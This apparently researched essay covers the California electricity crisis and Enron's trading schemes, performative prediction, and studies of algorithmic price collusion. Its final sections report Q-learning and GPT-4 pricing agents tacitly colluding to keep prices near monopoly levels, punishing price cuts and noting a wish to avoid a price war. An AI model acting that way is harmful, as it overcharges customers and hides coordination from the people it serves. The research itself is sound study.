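Buyers paid 23 percent more than they would have in a competitive market in the summer of 1999, and 98 percent more in the summer of 2000. A world model with a fixed markup based on 1999 would have greatly underestimated prices in 2000. To predict them, the model needed a markup that depends on how much spare capacity a seller's rivals have. Sellers' behavior was fairly stable when described this way, which is encouraging for modelers.

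### Was it really market power?

Joskow and Kahn built a similar benchmark and also found a large gap between actual and competitive prices from June to August 2000. They found that, in the most expensive hours, suppliers held back capacity that would have been profitable to run at those prices. They later found stronger evidence of withholding by three of the four large generating companies in southern California. The fourth, Duke Energy, had incentives to produce and behaved differently, as one would expect if incentives explain the withholding.

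The economists William Hogan and Scott Harvey disputed these conclusions in *On the Exercise of Market Power Through Strategic Withholding* (2001), and again that December in *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power in California*. They objected mainly that such a benchmark leaves out many of the limits on a real power plant. A plant may take hours to start, may have to stay on once it is running, or may be close to its yearly pollution limit. If the model ignores these limits, a plant that couldn't run looks like one whose owner withheld its power.

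Borenstein and colleagues answered several versions of this objection. Starting up fossil-fuel plants cost about $39 million over the whole period they studied, less than 1 percent of the amount they attributed to market power. If they had left out some other large cost, prices should also have exceeded their benchmark in the cooler months, when sellers have little market power, but the gap from December to April was under 2 percent in both years. California was a net exporter in only 17 of 22,681 hours, which is evidence against the suggestion that sellers were asking only for what they could have earned in neighboring states.

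The objection is stronger against estimates of wasted fuel. *Measuring Welfare in Restructured Electricity Markets* studied the market serving Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland. The usual method put production costs 13 to 21 percent above the competitive level in the first summer after restructuring, but a method that allowed for plants' operating limits gave a smaller loss. A similar correction in California would apply to the roughly $350 million of extra production costs. It wouldn't by itself explain why the average price in August 2000 was $166 when the benchmark was $76.

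A Cato Institute article raises a different problem. If the price never exceeds the running cost of the most expensive plant, its owner can't recover the cost of building it, and nobody will build the next one. Some gap between price and running cost is therefore necessary in a healthy market. But this gap should arise when capacity is short, and Borenstein and colleagues allowed for that by setting their competitive price at the price cap whenever simulated demand exceeded supply.

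The evidence for substantial market power is strong, but the 59 percent estimate is less certain than it looks. The researchers give a standard error of $430 million on their estimate of $4,448 million for 2000, but it accounts only for random breakdowns, not for possible errors in the cost model. The article's suggestion to measure withholding directly is sensible, and Joskow and Kahn's results on withholding also support the market-power explanation.

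### Drought, gas and regulation

The sellers didn't cause the conditions that made them pivotal. In *Western Energy Crisis Settlements*, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees American wholesale power markets, lists drought, inadequate infrastructure and a flawed market design as contributing causes of the crisis. Drought reduces the output of hydroelectric dams, so gas-fired plants have to make up the difference.

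Those plants were also becoming more expensive to run. According to FERC's *Final Report on Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003), natural gas in southern California averaged $13.42 per million British thermal units (Btu) from October 2000 to June 2001, compared with $6.39 for gas from the Southwest, including normal transport costs. An inefficient plant that uses 15 million Btu per MWh would spend $201 on fuel at the higher price and $96 at the lower. If that plant's fuel cost set the power price, a plant that used a third less gas would earn $67 per MWh after paying for fuel at the higher gas price and $32 at the lower. The owner of an efficient plant could therefore make more money when gas prices rose.

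FERC's staff concluded that scarce pipeline capacity explained part of the difference between the two gas prices, and that false price reports and manipulative trading also contributed. They added that once the pipelines were full, high power prices drove up the price of gas. A partial equilibrium model of the power market would leave out this effect because it treats the gas price as a given cost. An estimate of market power that counts the whole fuel bill as a production cost would also leave it out, although the highest gas prices came after the period that Borenstein and colleagues studied.

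Regulation froze retail prices, so the utilities had to keep selling power for less than they paid for it, and one of them went bankrupt. In December 2000, FERC let the utilities keep the output of their own remaining plants and sign long-term contracts, but by then high auction prices were raising contract prices too. FERC's staff estimated that if auction prices were twice what they should have been, contracts signed in early 2001 for power over the next one or two years would have been about 23 percent cheaper without the excess.

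### How a price cap led to false schedules

In May 2002, lawyers for the energy trading company Enron gave FERC internal Enron memos describing how the company's traders had made money from California's rules. Some of the traders' schemes were responses to how other companies had reacted to the price cap.

Buyers reacted first. Utilities could always buy in the real-time market at or below the cap, so they had little reason to pay more than that a day ahead. PG&E also tried to push the day-ahead price down by buying less. According to FERC, PG&E expected to need 9,060 MW for the hour after noon on August 26, 2000. It offered to buy all of this at prices up to $75, but only half of it at $200. The price was $249.39, and PG&E bought 3,813 MW.

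The remaining 5,200 MW or so had to come from the real-time market, which the designers had expected to handle less than 5 percent of the state's power. PG&E's bidding lowered the price of the power it bought a day ahead, but it raised the price of the power it bought later and left the ISO to find thousands of megawatts at the last minute.

Enron's traders wanted to sell in the real-time market, where prices were often higher. The rules required every company to submit a balanced schedule, with as much demand as generation. Enron got around this by reporting demand that didn't exist, a strategy it called "Fat Boy." A company with 700 MW of generation and customers who needed 500 MW would report a demand of 700 MW. The unused 200 MW then went to the real-time market.

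In one episode, unexpected demand on May 20 and 21, 2000, pushed the real-time price to $750 while the day-ahead price was $40 to $50. Enron and a Canadian company responded on May 22 by scheduling 1,000 to 2,000 MW too much. They did it again the next day, still reacting to the earlier price, but the real-time price dropped to around $200 and the day-ahead price rose to between $300 and $500, so the scheme was unprofitable for a while.

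FERC's staff regarded Fat Boy as a violation because it relied on false information, but concluded that it didn't set the real-time price, since the sellers accepted whatever the price was. They considered the utilities' underbuying the more serious problem. One company said the ISO had even created an artificial customer so that the company could submit a balanced schedule. But a filing published by the California Attorney General alleged that false schedules were meant to increase scarcity and prices in the day-ahead market.

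### Exports that came back, and power that never moved

The price cap applied only in California, so sellers could avoid it by exporting power. FERC cites a General Accounting Office finding that exports from May to October 2000 were about 200 percent higher than in the same months of 1998 or 1999. California still imported more than it exported in almost every hour, but each exported megawatt had to be replaced. FERC's staff thought these sales were rational for each company, and blamed rules that capped prices in California but not in neighboring states.

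In a scheme called "Ricochet," traders sent power out of California and then sold it back to the ISO. When the real-time market ran short, the ISO bought emergency supplies outside it, usually at prices above the cap. Suppose a trader bought 100 MW a day ahead at $250 per MWh, paid a company in another state $10 per MWh to take it, and sold it back to the ISO in an emergency at $400. The trader would make $14,000 an hour, even though the shortage might not have happened if the power had stayed in California. FERC's staff called this an exercise of market power because the ISO couldn't refuse without risking blackouts.

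Other schemes exploited how the ISO handled overloaded lines. When companies had scheduled more power on a line than it could carry, the ISO paid anyone who scheduled power in the opposite direction, because that would relieve the line. In "Death Star," Enron scheduled power against the congestion and then back to where it started over lines that the ISO didn't control, so no power moved and the overloaded line got no relief. At $50 per MWh, a 100 MW loop would bring in $5,000 an hour, less the cost of using the other lines.

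Enron also paid $3.6 million for the right to collect congestion charges on 1,000 MW of a main line between northern and southern California, then reported false locations for its customers to make the line look more congested. The rights brought in about $33 million in July and August 2000. But FERC's staff found that the false schedules had hardly changed the charge, because the much larger utilities were setting it with their own bids.

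FERC's staff could not calculate the total cost of these schemes because nobody could match every trade to a scheme. The gains they did report are small compared with the $4.4 billion attributed to market power in a single summer. Ten companies may have made close to $10 million from Ricochet in the first week of December 2000. Five companies gained $57 million by selling reserve capacity and buying it back at a lower price, which was legal if they actually had the capacity to sell. Even with all of Enron's $33 million included, the total is about $100 million. That covers only some of the trades and excludes any effect on the prices other people paid, but it suggests that the famous schemes were a minor part of the crisis.

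Designers could have found some of the schemes by checking the rules alone. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FERC Says Enron Exploited Loopholes*, FERC traced nine of the strategies in the memos, including Death Star and Ricochet, to flaws in the market's design, and said a few others depended on false information. A verifier could check whether any set of schedules that moves no power can earn a payment, without forecasting what anyone will do. A pivotal seller's $250 bid is harder to rule out by checking the rules because it can comply with all of them.

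### JP Morgan and the redesigned market

California opened a redesigned market in 2009. It set a separate price at each point on the network, which made loops like Death Star much less profitable. But the new rules included payments that traders could exploit in other ways.

One rule that sellers bid against was the *make-whole payment*. The operator may need to keep a plant running all day even though the market price doesn't cover its costs. The owner would refuse to run at a loss, so the operator pays the shortfall. If a plant declares costs of $100,000 for a day and earns $35,000 from the market, the operator adds $65,000. If the true cost was $50,000, the owner makes a $50,000 profit from a plant that should have stayed off.

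California's rules let power plant owners declare some costs at up to twice the estimated level, to allow for uncertainty. The bank JP Morgan controlled the output of several old gas-fired plants. It bid very low energy prices to get such plants switched on, then collected payments at the inflated rates. FERC's investigators identified 12 bidding strategies that the bank used in California and the Midwest between 2010 and 2012. In July 2013, its energy subsidiary agreed to pay $410 million, including a $285 million penalty and $125 million in returned profits. The subsidiary admitted the facts in the settlement but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

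As in 2000, the software chose correctly from the bids it received. The designers added the make-whole payment to solve a real problem, and a model that assumed owners would bid the same way with or without the payment would have shown it working.

### Replacing bids automatically

American grid operators now limit market power before the auction clears. In California, the software identifies areas where a full transmission line keeps out cheaper power, then tests whether each area could meet its needs without its three largest suppliers. If the area couldn't, the software lowers high bids there to the supplier's estimated costs, usually plus 10 percent, or to the competitive price outside the area, whichever is higher. Some other operators intervene only when a bid is well above the seller's usual level and would noticeably change the price.

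If the pivotal seller with 300 MW were in such an area, the software would replace its $250 bid with $33, and buyers would pay $33,000 for the hour instead of $250,000. PJM is the largest American power market. For years, its monitor has rated the structure of PJM's local markets as uncompetitive but their prices as competitive, and it gives much of the credit to limits on bids.

This protection depends on the cost estimate. If someone manipulates the gas price used in the estimate, the software will accept an inflated bid. Costs are even harder to estimate for batteries and hydroelectric dams, because their main cost of selling power now is losing the chance to sell it later at an unknown price. An estimate that is too low could empty a battery before the evening peak, while one that is too high leaves sellers room to exercise market power.

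Lowering bids also doesn't help when an owner claims a plant is broken, so operators need separate rules that require owners to offer their capacity, and inspections to verify reported breakdowns. The JP Morgan case shows why bid limits must cover start-up and other declared costs as well as the price of energy.

The main advantage of limiting bids is that a verifier doesn't have to predict them. (Another approach is to design an auction in which sellers earn the most by bidding honestly.) If every seller has to offer its full capacity at no more than 110 percent of its true cost, and there is enough capacity to meet demand, the price can't exceed 110 percent of the running cost of the most expensive plant needed. This holds whether human traders or learning algorithms choose the bids. The verifier still has to check that the cost estimates are right and that the software applies the limit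 to every seller that could be pivotal.

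## Prediction rules that change what they predict

Limiting bids leaves the verifier with less behavior to predict, but many AI systems exist only to make predictions about people, who then react to those predictions. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) called such predictions *performative* and identified conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a model that needs no further change after people react to it.

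### Stable rules and optimal rules

Let θ stand for the parameters of a prediction rule, the numbers that training adjusts. (In Lucas's equations, θ described the economy, but here it belongs to the rule.) Using the rule produces data from a distribution D(θ), which covers both people's characteristics and what happens to them. A loss function, such as the squared error, scores each prediction. The *performative risk* is the rule's average loss on the data that it produces itself:

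PR(θ) = average loss of θ on D(θ).

A rule is *performatively optimal* if no other rule has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it does at least as well as any other rule on the data it produces, so retraining on those data gives back the same rule. A modeler can test for stability by comparing rules on that fixed set of data, but testing for optimality requires judging each alternative on the different data that it would have produced.

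Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that the two can differ, and their example also works with borrowers. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of customers. Before it makes any predictions, 70 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B repay their loans. The bank then starts offering better terms to people it expects to repay. Each percentage point by which a prediction exceeds 50 raises the repayment rate by 0.2 points, and each point below 50 lowers it by 0.2 points.

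| Rule | Predicted for A | A who repay | Predicted for B | B who repay | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the old data | 70% | 74% | 30% | 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 16.7% | 23.3% | 0.183 |

The stable rule's predictions are correct for both groups, but the optimal rule has a lower average error even though its predictions are wrong for both. Its exaggerated predictions push borrowers toward outcomes that are easier to predict, partly by making more people in group B default. If a specification requires at least 28 percent of group B to repay, all three rules violate it, although a check against the old data would show 30 percent repaying.

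A modeler can confirm that a rule is stable by using it, collecting data and retraining. Confirming that it is optimal is much harder, because the modeler needs to know how people would react to every other rule (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

### When retraining settles down

Companies often deal with shifting data by retraining their models on the latest data. Suppose a shop forecasts that it will sell θ boxes of a product a week, and displays the product more prominently when the forecast is high. Average sales are then 10 + aθ. The forecast that minimizes squared error is the average, so each retraining sets

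new θ = 10 + a × old θ.

If a is 0.5 and the shop starts with a forecast of 0, later forecasts are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they settle at 20. If a is 1.2, they are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and they keep growing. The only stable forecast is then −50, but sales can't be negative, and retraining moves away from that value anyway. In practice, some limit stops the growth. If the software caps forecasts at 100, retraining stops there while the shop sells 130 boxes. Formally, 100 is now stable, because no permitted forecast would be closer to actual sales.

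Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable forecast by *a*. Removing 99 percent of the initial distance takes seven retrainings when *a* is 0.5 and 90 when *a* is 0.95.

Predicting a long trip keeps drivers away, which makes the trip shorter. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) model this case in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*. Suppose a trip normally takes 30 minutes, rain adds 12, and each minute predicted above 30 shortens the trip by half a minute. If an app first predicts 42 minutes on rainy days, repeated retraining will change its prediction to 36, then 39, then 37.5, until it settles at 38. In this model, the rule that retraining settles on is also optimal.

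Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition under which retraining converges to a single stable rule:

ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the *sensitivity*, the most the data can move per unit change in θ. The *strong convexity* γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and the *smoothness* constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as θ or the data change. The sensitivity must be smaller than the strong convexity divided by the smoothness constant. Each retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable rule by at most εβ/γ. For the shop's squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that a lies between −1 and 1.

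When reactions are weak, stable and optimal rules are also close together. Perdomo and colleagues showed that they are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is an upper bound on how fast the loss changes with the data.

If any of these assumptions fails, retraining may never settle, even when reactions are simple. Suppose software forecasts each day the chance that a power line will overload. If the forecast is above 50 percent, the operator asks customers to use less power and the line is fine. Otherwise, nobody acts and the line overloads. A forecast of 0 percent leads to an overload, so retraining on that day's result raises the forecast to 100 percent. The operator then prevents the overload, and the next retraining lowers the forecast to 0 again. The cycle repeats forever because no single forecast is stable.

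Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the basic framework also assumes people react to each rule as if it were the first. Real borrowers who learned a trick under last year's rule will still know it this year.

### People who change their data at a cost

The bank's customers in the table did not try to influence the predictions. Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo and others studied people who do, in a model called *strategic classification*. A person with features x can change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and chooses the x′ that maximizes

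benefit from the decision − c(x, x′).

Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a special case of performative prediction in which D(θ) consists of everyone's best responses to the rule.

Suppose a lender approves anyone with a score of at least 60, a loan is worth $200 to an applicant, and each extra point costs $20 to obtain. Everyone who starts above 50 will then reach 60. If the lender raises the cutoff to 70, only people who started above 60 will get loans, as originally intended, but somebody who started at 65 now has to spend $100 to qualify. (A lender who allows for such reactions in advance is the leader in a Stackelberg game.)

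This model describes gaming, in which applicants' scores change but their ability to repay does not. Similarly, a spammer who avoids certain words gets past the filter, but the message is still spam. Real improvement also changes the outcome, as when students prepare for an exam by learning the subject.

*Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) studies a model of hiring in which the employer's hiring rule changes how many workers are skilled. Each worker decides whether to acquire a skill, and the employer hires anyone who scores above a cutoff on an imperfect test. Suppose the job is worth $10,000 to a worker, and 80 percent of skilled workers and 30 percent of unskilled ones pass. Acquiring the skill then raises a worker's expected pay by $5,000, so workers who can train for less than that will do so. If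 the employer lowers the cutoff so that 95 percent of skilled workers and 70 percent of unskilled ones pass, the gain is only $2,500 and fewer people train.

Somerstep and colleagues proved that, in a simple version of the model, employers who anticipate this reaction earn more and have a more skilled workforce to choose from. But in simulations of a more detailed labor market, these employers reduced workers' total welfare. Because training is costly, workers can end up worse off even when their skills really improve.

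Average scores can rise because people game the rule or because they improve. A modeler can't tell which from the scores alone and needs later outcomes, such as whether people who raised their scores repay as often as people who had high scores all along.

### A scoring rule tested in Kenya

Lenders in several developing countries use mobile phone data to decide who gets a loan, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their credit limits. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured this kind of adaptation in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya.

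Researchers built an app that recorded how participants used their phones and offered them rewards for being classified in certain ways. For example, some were offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app predicted from their phone use that they had a high income, and others were offered a reward if it predicted that they were intelligent. The researchers also varied how much participants knew about the prediction rule. When the researchers disclosed it, the predictive performance of standard machine-learning rules fell by 23 percent on average.

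To design a more robust rule, the researchers first measured how hard each habit was to change by paying randomly chosen people to change one habit at a time. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier than calls. The variation in call length was harder to change than the average length. The new rule gave less weight to habits that were easy to change, and disclosing it reduced its performance by only about 8 percent.

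In their model, the rule loses accuracy mostly because people differ in how they respond to it. If everyone makes three extra calls a week, the lender can subtract three and predict as well as before. But if some people make nine extra calls and others make none, the number of calls partly measures who is good at gaming the rule. This can even improve the predictions if the people who game the rule most easily are the ones the lender is looking for.

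Retraining is a poor substitute for measuring how hard it is for people to manipulate the behavior a rule relies on. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues chose to show how ordinary methods can fail, the squared error of a standard rule rose from 0.27 to 3,961 once people reacted to it. Retraining on only the latest round of data never settled. Retraining on data from all earlier rounds reduced the error to 626, then 8.4, and after a thousand rounds to 1.96. A rule designed to account for manipulation had an error of 1.94 from the start.

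The 23 percent figure is specific to one set of rewards and predictions. Real borrowers may try harder to game the rules when a loan is at stake, though lenders usually keep their rules secret. Public programs can have the same problem on a much larger scale. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of Colombia in which local officials learned how the government decided who was eligible for benefits. The resulting manipulation amounted to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget.

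### How far a firm can steer people

A firm can also try to change people's behavior deliberately. A video platform, for instance, could reward creators for making more predictable videos. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of this ability. Let z(u) be participant u's data now and z_f(u) the same person's data if the firm takes action f. The firm's *performative power* is

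P = the maximum, over all its possible actions f, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u).

If a platform can change its ranking in only two ways, one that would alter every viewer's daily watching by 4 minutes and one that would alter it by 10, its power is 10 minutes. The definition doesn't involve prices or require deciding which companies are in the same market.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm with little performative power, P, has little to gain from steering. If such a firm, which resembles a price taker, simply trains on past data, its performative risk is at most 4LP above the optimum, where L again limits how fast the loss changes with the data.

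How a firm's power relates to its market share depends on how people choose between firms. If C identical firms split participants equally and no one switches, each firm has 1/C of a monopolist's power. As the number of firms grows, their prediction rules approach a performatively stable point. If the firms colluded, they could choose the performatively optimal point, as a monopolist would. Twenty lenders that use the same scoring software and update it on the same day could also influence borrowers much as one large lender would, even though each has only 5 percent of the market.

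In another of the researchers' models, people always switch to the firm that offers them more. Two competing firms then have no performative power, as long as each considers only rules that don't lose money. A firm with half the market can therefore have half of a monopolist's power or none, depending on how easily people can leave. Even a monopolist has power only to the extent that its service is better than people's other options.

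Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) that an investigator can use the measure before a change, to find out whether a platform could cause it, or afterward. For example, an experiment might show how many clicks an item loses when it moves from first place to second. The platform could swap the top two items for everyone, so this loss is a lower bound on its power, as long as what one viewer sees doesn't affect what others click.

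A verifier needs an upper bound instead. If P is at most 10 minutes and a harm score rises by at most 0.2 points per minute, then no action the firm considered can change the average score by more than 2 points through people's reactions. This bound covers only the average, so a tenth of viewers might still change by 100 minutes each.

### Stability for any pattern of reactions

Until recently, most proofs of stability assumed that small changes to a prediction rule cause small reactions. That assumption fails whenever somebody acts on a cutoff. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give the example of Wisconsin public schools, which offer extra help to students whose predicted probability of graduating is below a cutoff. Students' actual chances of graduating jump at that cutoff.

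Farina and Perdomo avoided the assumption by letting the owner choose at random among several rules. Such a mixture is stable if no single rule would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. They proved that any *no-regret* learning algorithm leads to a stable mixture. An algorithm's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single rule on the same data. "No regret" means that regret divided by T shrinks toward zero as T grows. A mixture that gives equal probability to each of the T rules the algorithm chose is within regret/T of being stable, on average over the data collected.

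The proof works for any distribution map D because no-regret algorithms keep regret low even when an opponent sees each rule before choosing the data. People who react to a rule can't produce worse data than such an opponent could. Farina and Perdomo extend the result to several firms learning at once, and to people whose reactions depend on every earlier rule.

In the power-line example, retraining on the whole history instead of only the latest day makes the forecasts converge to 50 percent. They start at 0 and are then 100, 50, 67, 50, 60, 50 and 57 percent. The line overloads every other day, so no fixed forecast would have done better on those data than 50 percent.

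This method can require a great many rules. With an ordinary convex loss, the guaranteed gap from stability shrinks like 1/√T, so reducing it from 0.1 to 0.001 takes 10,000 times as many rounds. A company may be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, therefore designed an algorithm for which the number of releases grows roughly like

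d × log(1/gap),

where d is the number of parameters. The same reduction now takes only about three times as many releases. They also proved that, when the gap has to be very small, no method can do much better in the worst case.

Each release shows which direction would lower the loss, and the algorithm discards the rules on the other side. With one parameter, this is similar to repeatedly halving an interval. A forecast of 50 percent leads to an overload, so it is too low. Forecasts of 75, 62.5 and 56.25 percent then turn out to be too high. After ten releases, the search has narrowed to the range between 50 and about 50.1 percent. Using each endpoint half the time is almost stable.

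If reactions are weak enough that εβ/γ is at most 1, the owner can replace the mixture with a single rule whose parameters are the average of the mixture's. Otherwise, two identical applicants may get different scores by chance. Both methods also need a loss that is convex in the parameters, which neural networks generally don't have. For one non-convex loss, Farina and Perdomo showed that every mixture is at least 0.25 away from stability.

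### Why a stable rule can still be unsafe

The stable mixture in the power-line example lets the line overload on half of all days. A forecast of 100 percent every day would prevent every overload, but it would always be wrong, with a squared error of 1 compared with 0.25 for the mixture. An algorithm that minimizes prediction error will therefore not select the constant 100 percent forecast, even though it is the safest rule.

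Choosing the performatively optimal rule doesn't help. It always forecasts exactly 50 percent, a level at which the operator doesn't act, so the line overloads every day. If the operator also acted at exactly 50 percent, the same forecast would prevent every overload. The squared error is 0.25 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the line is safe.

Stable rules may predict poorly. Farina and Perdomo cite worst-case examples in which the stable rule has the highest performative risk of any rule, and they leave open which conditions would make stable rules optimal. Searching for a stable rule is also risky, because each rule released during the search is tested on real people. For example, a power line's specification must hold even on days when the algorithm tests a forecast that turns out to be too low.

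Stability does help a verifier estimate the world model's error rate under the new policy. Data collected while a stable rule is in use come from people who are already reacting to it, and the owner has no reason to replace the rule after retraining on those data. The verifier can check the specification against the data, but should check each rule in a mixture separately, since a mixture that is safe on average may include an unsafe rule.

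## When the other participants are learning algorithms too

Borrowers who react to a lender's scoring rule are usually people, but two competing shops may both react to each other's prices using software that keeps learning from recent sales. Each program is then part of the other's environment, so a proof about one program facing a fixed rival doesn't apply when both are learning.

Even programs that don't learn can show the problem. Suppose one shop's software sets its price 10 percent above its rival's last price, because the shop offers better service, and the rival's software sets its price 5 percent below the first shop's. Against a competitor that stays at $20, the first program always charges $22 and the second always charges $19. When they face each other, each round multiplies the price by 1.10 × 0.95, or 1.045, so a $20 product costs about $180 after 50 rounds.

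A pair of programs is harder to analyze when both are learning, because their decision rules change. By the time one program has found its best response to the other's rule, that rule may have changed.

### How two learning sellers raised their prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers of similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In each period, both sellers choose one of 15 prices at the same time, and the seller with the lower price sells more. Each seller chooses its prices using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that stores an estimate of how profitable each price is in each situation.

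The situation consists of the two prices from the previous period. There are 225 possible pairs and 15 prices to choose from, so each program stores 3,375 estimates. After each period, it updates the estimate for the price it just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

Here α controls how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ, set to 0.95 in the main experiment, is the weight on future profit. The programs often choose prices at random at first, but do so less over time. They start with no knowledge of demand, cannot communicate, and are not instructed to cooperate.

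The researchers measured the result with

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

When each of the two sellers sets the price that maximizes its own profit in a single period, given the other's price, both charge about 1.47 and earn the competitive profit of about 0.22 per period. If both charge the price that maximizes their combined profit, about 1.93, each earns the monopoly profit of about 0.34. Δ measures how far profit rises from the competitive level toward the monopoly level, as a percentage of the gap between them. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, average Δ ranged from 70 to 90 percent. In the combination that the researchers studied most closely, it was 85 percent, or a profit of about 0.32.

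To find out why neither seller undercut the other, the researchers let the programs settle, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. Suppose both had settled on 1.78. A cut to about 1.60 raises that seller's profit from 0.32 to 0.36 in that period. The other program responds by cutting its price by 13 percent, to about 1.54. If both charge that price, each earns only 0.25. Prices then usually return to their old level within 5 to 7 periods.

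The price cut typically reduced the seller's total profit by 3 to 4 percent, after discounting later profits, and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Economists call this *tacit collusion*, where sellers keep prices high without any agreement because each would lose from the other's reaction to a cut.

With three sellers Δ fell to 64 percent, and with four it fell to 56 percent.

### Objections to the experiment

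With mid-range settings, the sellers took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits began to rise much earlier, and that firms could train their software in simulations before using it. But when the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, Δ dropped from 85 to about 20 percent. It then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time, so the earlier training helped somewhat.

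A second objection is that high prices may come from poor learning. Suppose two programs without memory tend to raise and lower their prices together. Each then mostly charges a high price when its rival does too, and a low price when its rival's is low. It therefore estimates that high prices are more profitable, although undercutting a high-priced rival would earn even more. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling" in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022). In one version of their two-action game, programs would have to choose at random about 70 percent of the time to rule it out, whereas researchers typically use 10 percent or less.

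Small changes can remove this effect. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports Banchio and Skrzypacz's finding that bidding programs stop colluding if they are given the last winning bid and calculate what other bids would have earned. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), programs without memory earned roughly competitive profits when they never changed prices at the same moment. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) concludes that high prices among such programs eventually collapse, though slowly.

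These results are less damaging to the 2020 experiment, because its sellers do have memory. When Calvano and colleagues removed that memory, profits fell almost to the competitive level. Reducing δ to 0.35, so that the programs gave little weight to future profit, lowered Δ to 16 percent. In the main experiment, each program was also close to its best response, usually giving up less than 0.5 percent of its possible profit. Poor learning alone would not explain all of this. Customers pay too much whatever the cause, but if it is poor learning, a seller with better software has a reason to cut its price.

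Both sellers also used the same kind of algorithm, and coordination might be harder between different kinds. Experiments with language models have since tested this.

### Petrol stations in Germany

All of these results come from simulations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the main statistical evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. Pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it. The researchers therefore looked for sudden changes in how each station set prices. If a station goes from changing its price four times a day for years to twelve times a day, it has probably installed new software.

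Stations may also adopt software because their owners already expect higher profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption decisions by company headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. A headquarters is less likely to base its decision on conditions at any one station.

Margins, the difference between price and cost, rose only at stations that had competitors. The 2020 working paper by Assad and colleagues found that in markets with two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted the software but rose 28 percent when both did. A station that earned 8 cents a liter before would earn about 10 cents afterward, so the pump price would rise by much less than 28 percent.

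Weaker competition is a more likely explanation than better demand prediction, which should have benefited stations without competitors too. The researchers saw prices but not the programs that set them, so they can't tell how the software weakened competition. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, write only that adoption "may have softened competition."

### RealPage and American rents

Competitors can also coordinate by following the same program's recommendations. RealPage sells software that gives landlords daily rent recommendations. In a class action, renters alleged that landlords shared confidential data on rents and vacancies through the software and used its recommendations to charge more than they could have in a competitive market.

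The US Department of Justice also sued RealPage, and the two sides announced a settlement in November 2025. According to The MortgagePoint's *RealPage Agrees to Settle Antitrust Lawsuit With DOJ Over Rent Algorithm* (2025), the settlement lets the company train its software on nonpublic data only if the data are at least a year old. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026).

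On October 15, 2026, another federal judge gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million between renters and 41 landlords and property managers. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that these companies deny wrongdoing, that the court has not ruled on the allegations, and that the renters' claims against RealPage continue. The formula for dividing the money uses estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 percent, depending on the local market, or $30 to $195 a month on a rent of $1,500. No court has confirmed these estimates.

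RealPage argues that its data lowered rents, because the rents people pay are typically below the advertised ones. The settlements did not resolve that dispute, so they are weaker evidence about prices than the German study. But they show that competitors can share a pricing system without any program learning to punish price cuts.

### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without years of trial and error. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of simulated market for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation.

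The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts. The first included an instruction not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and the second included a statement that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. The agents given the first prompt already had the information that lower prices increase sales, so the difference came from what the prompts emphasized.

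The agents sometimes wrote in their notes about avoiding a price war. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding one. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The researchers report that their main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

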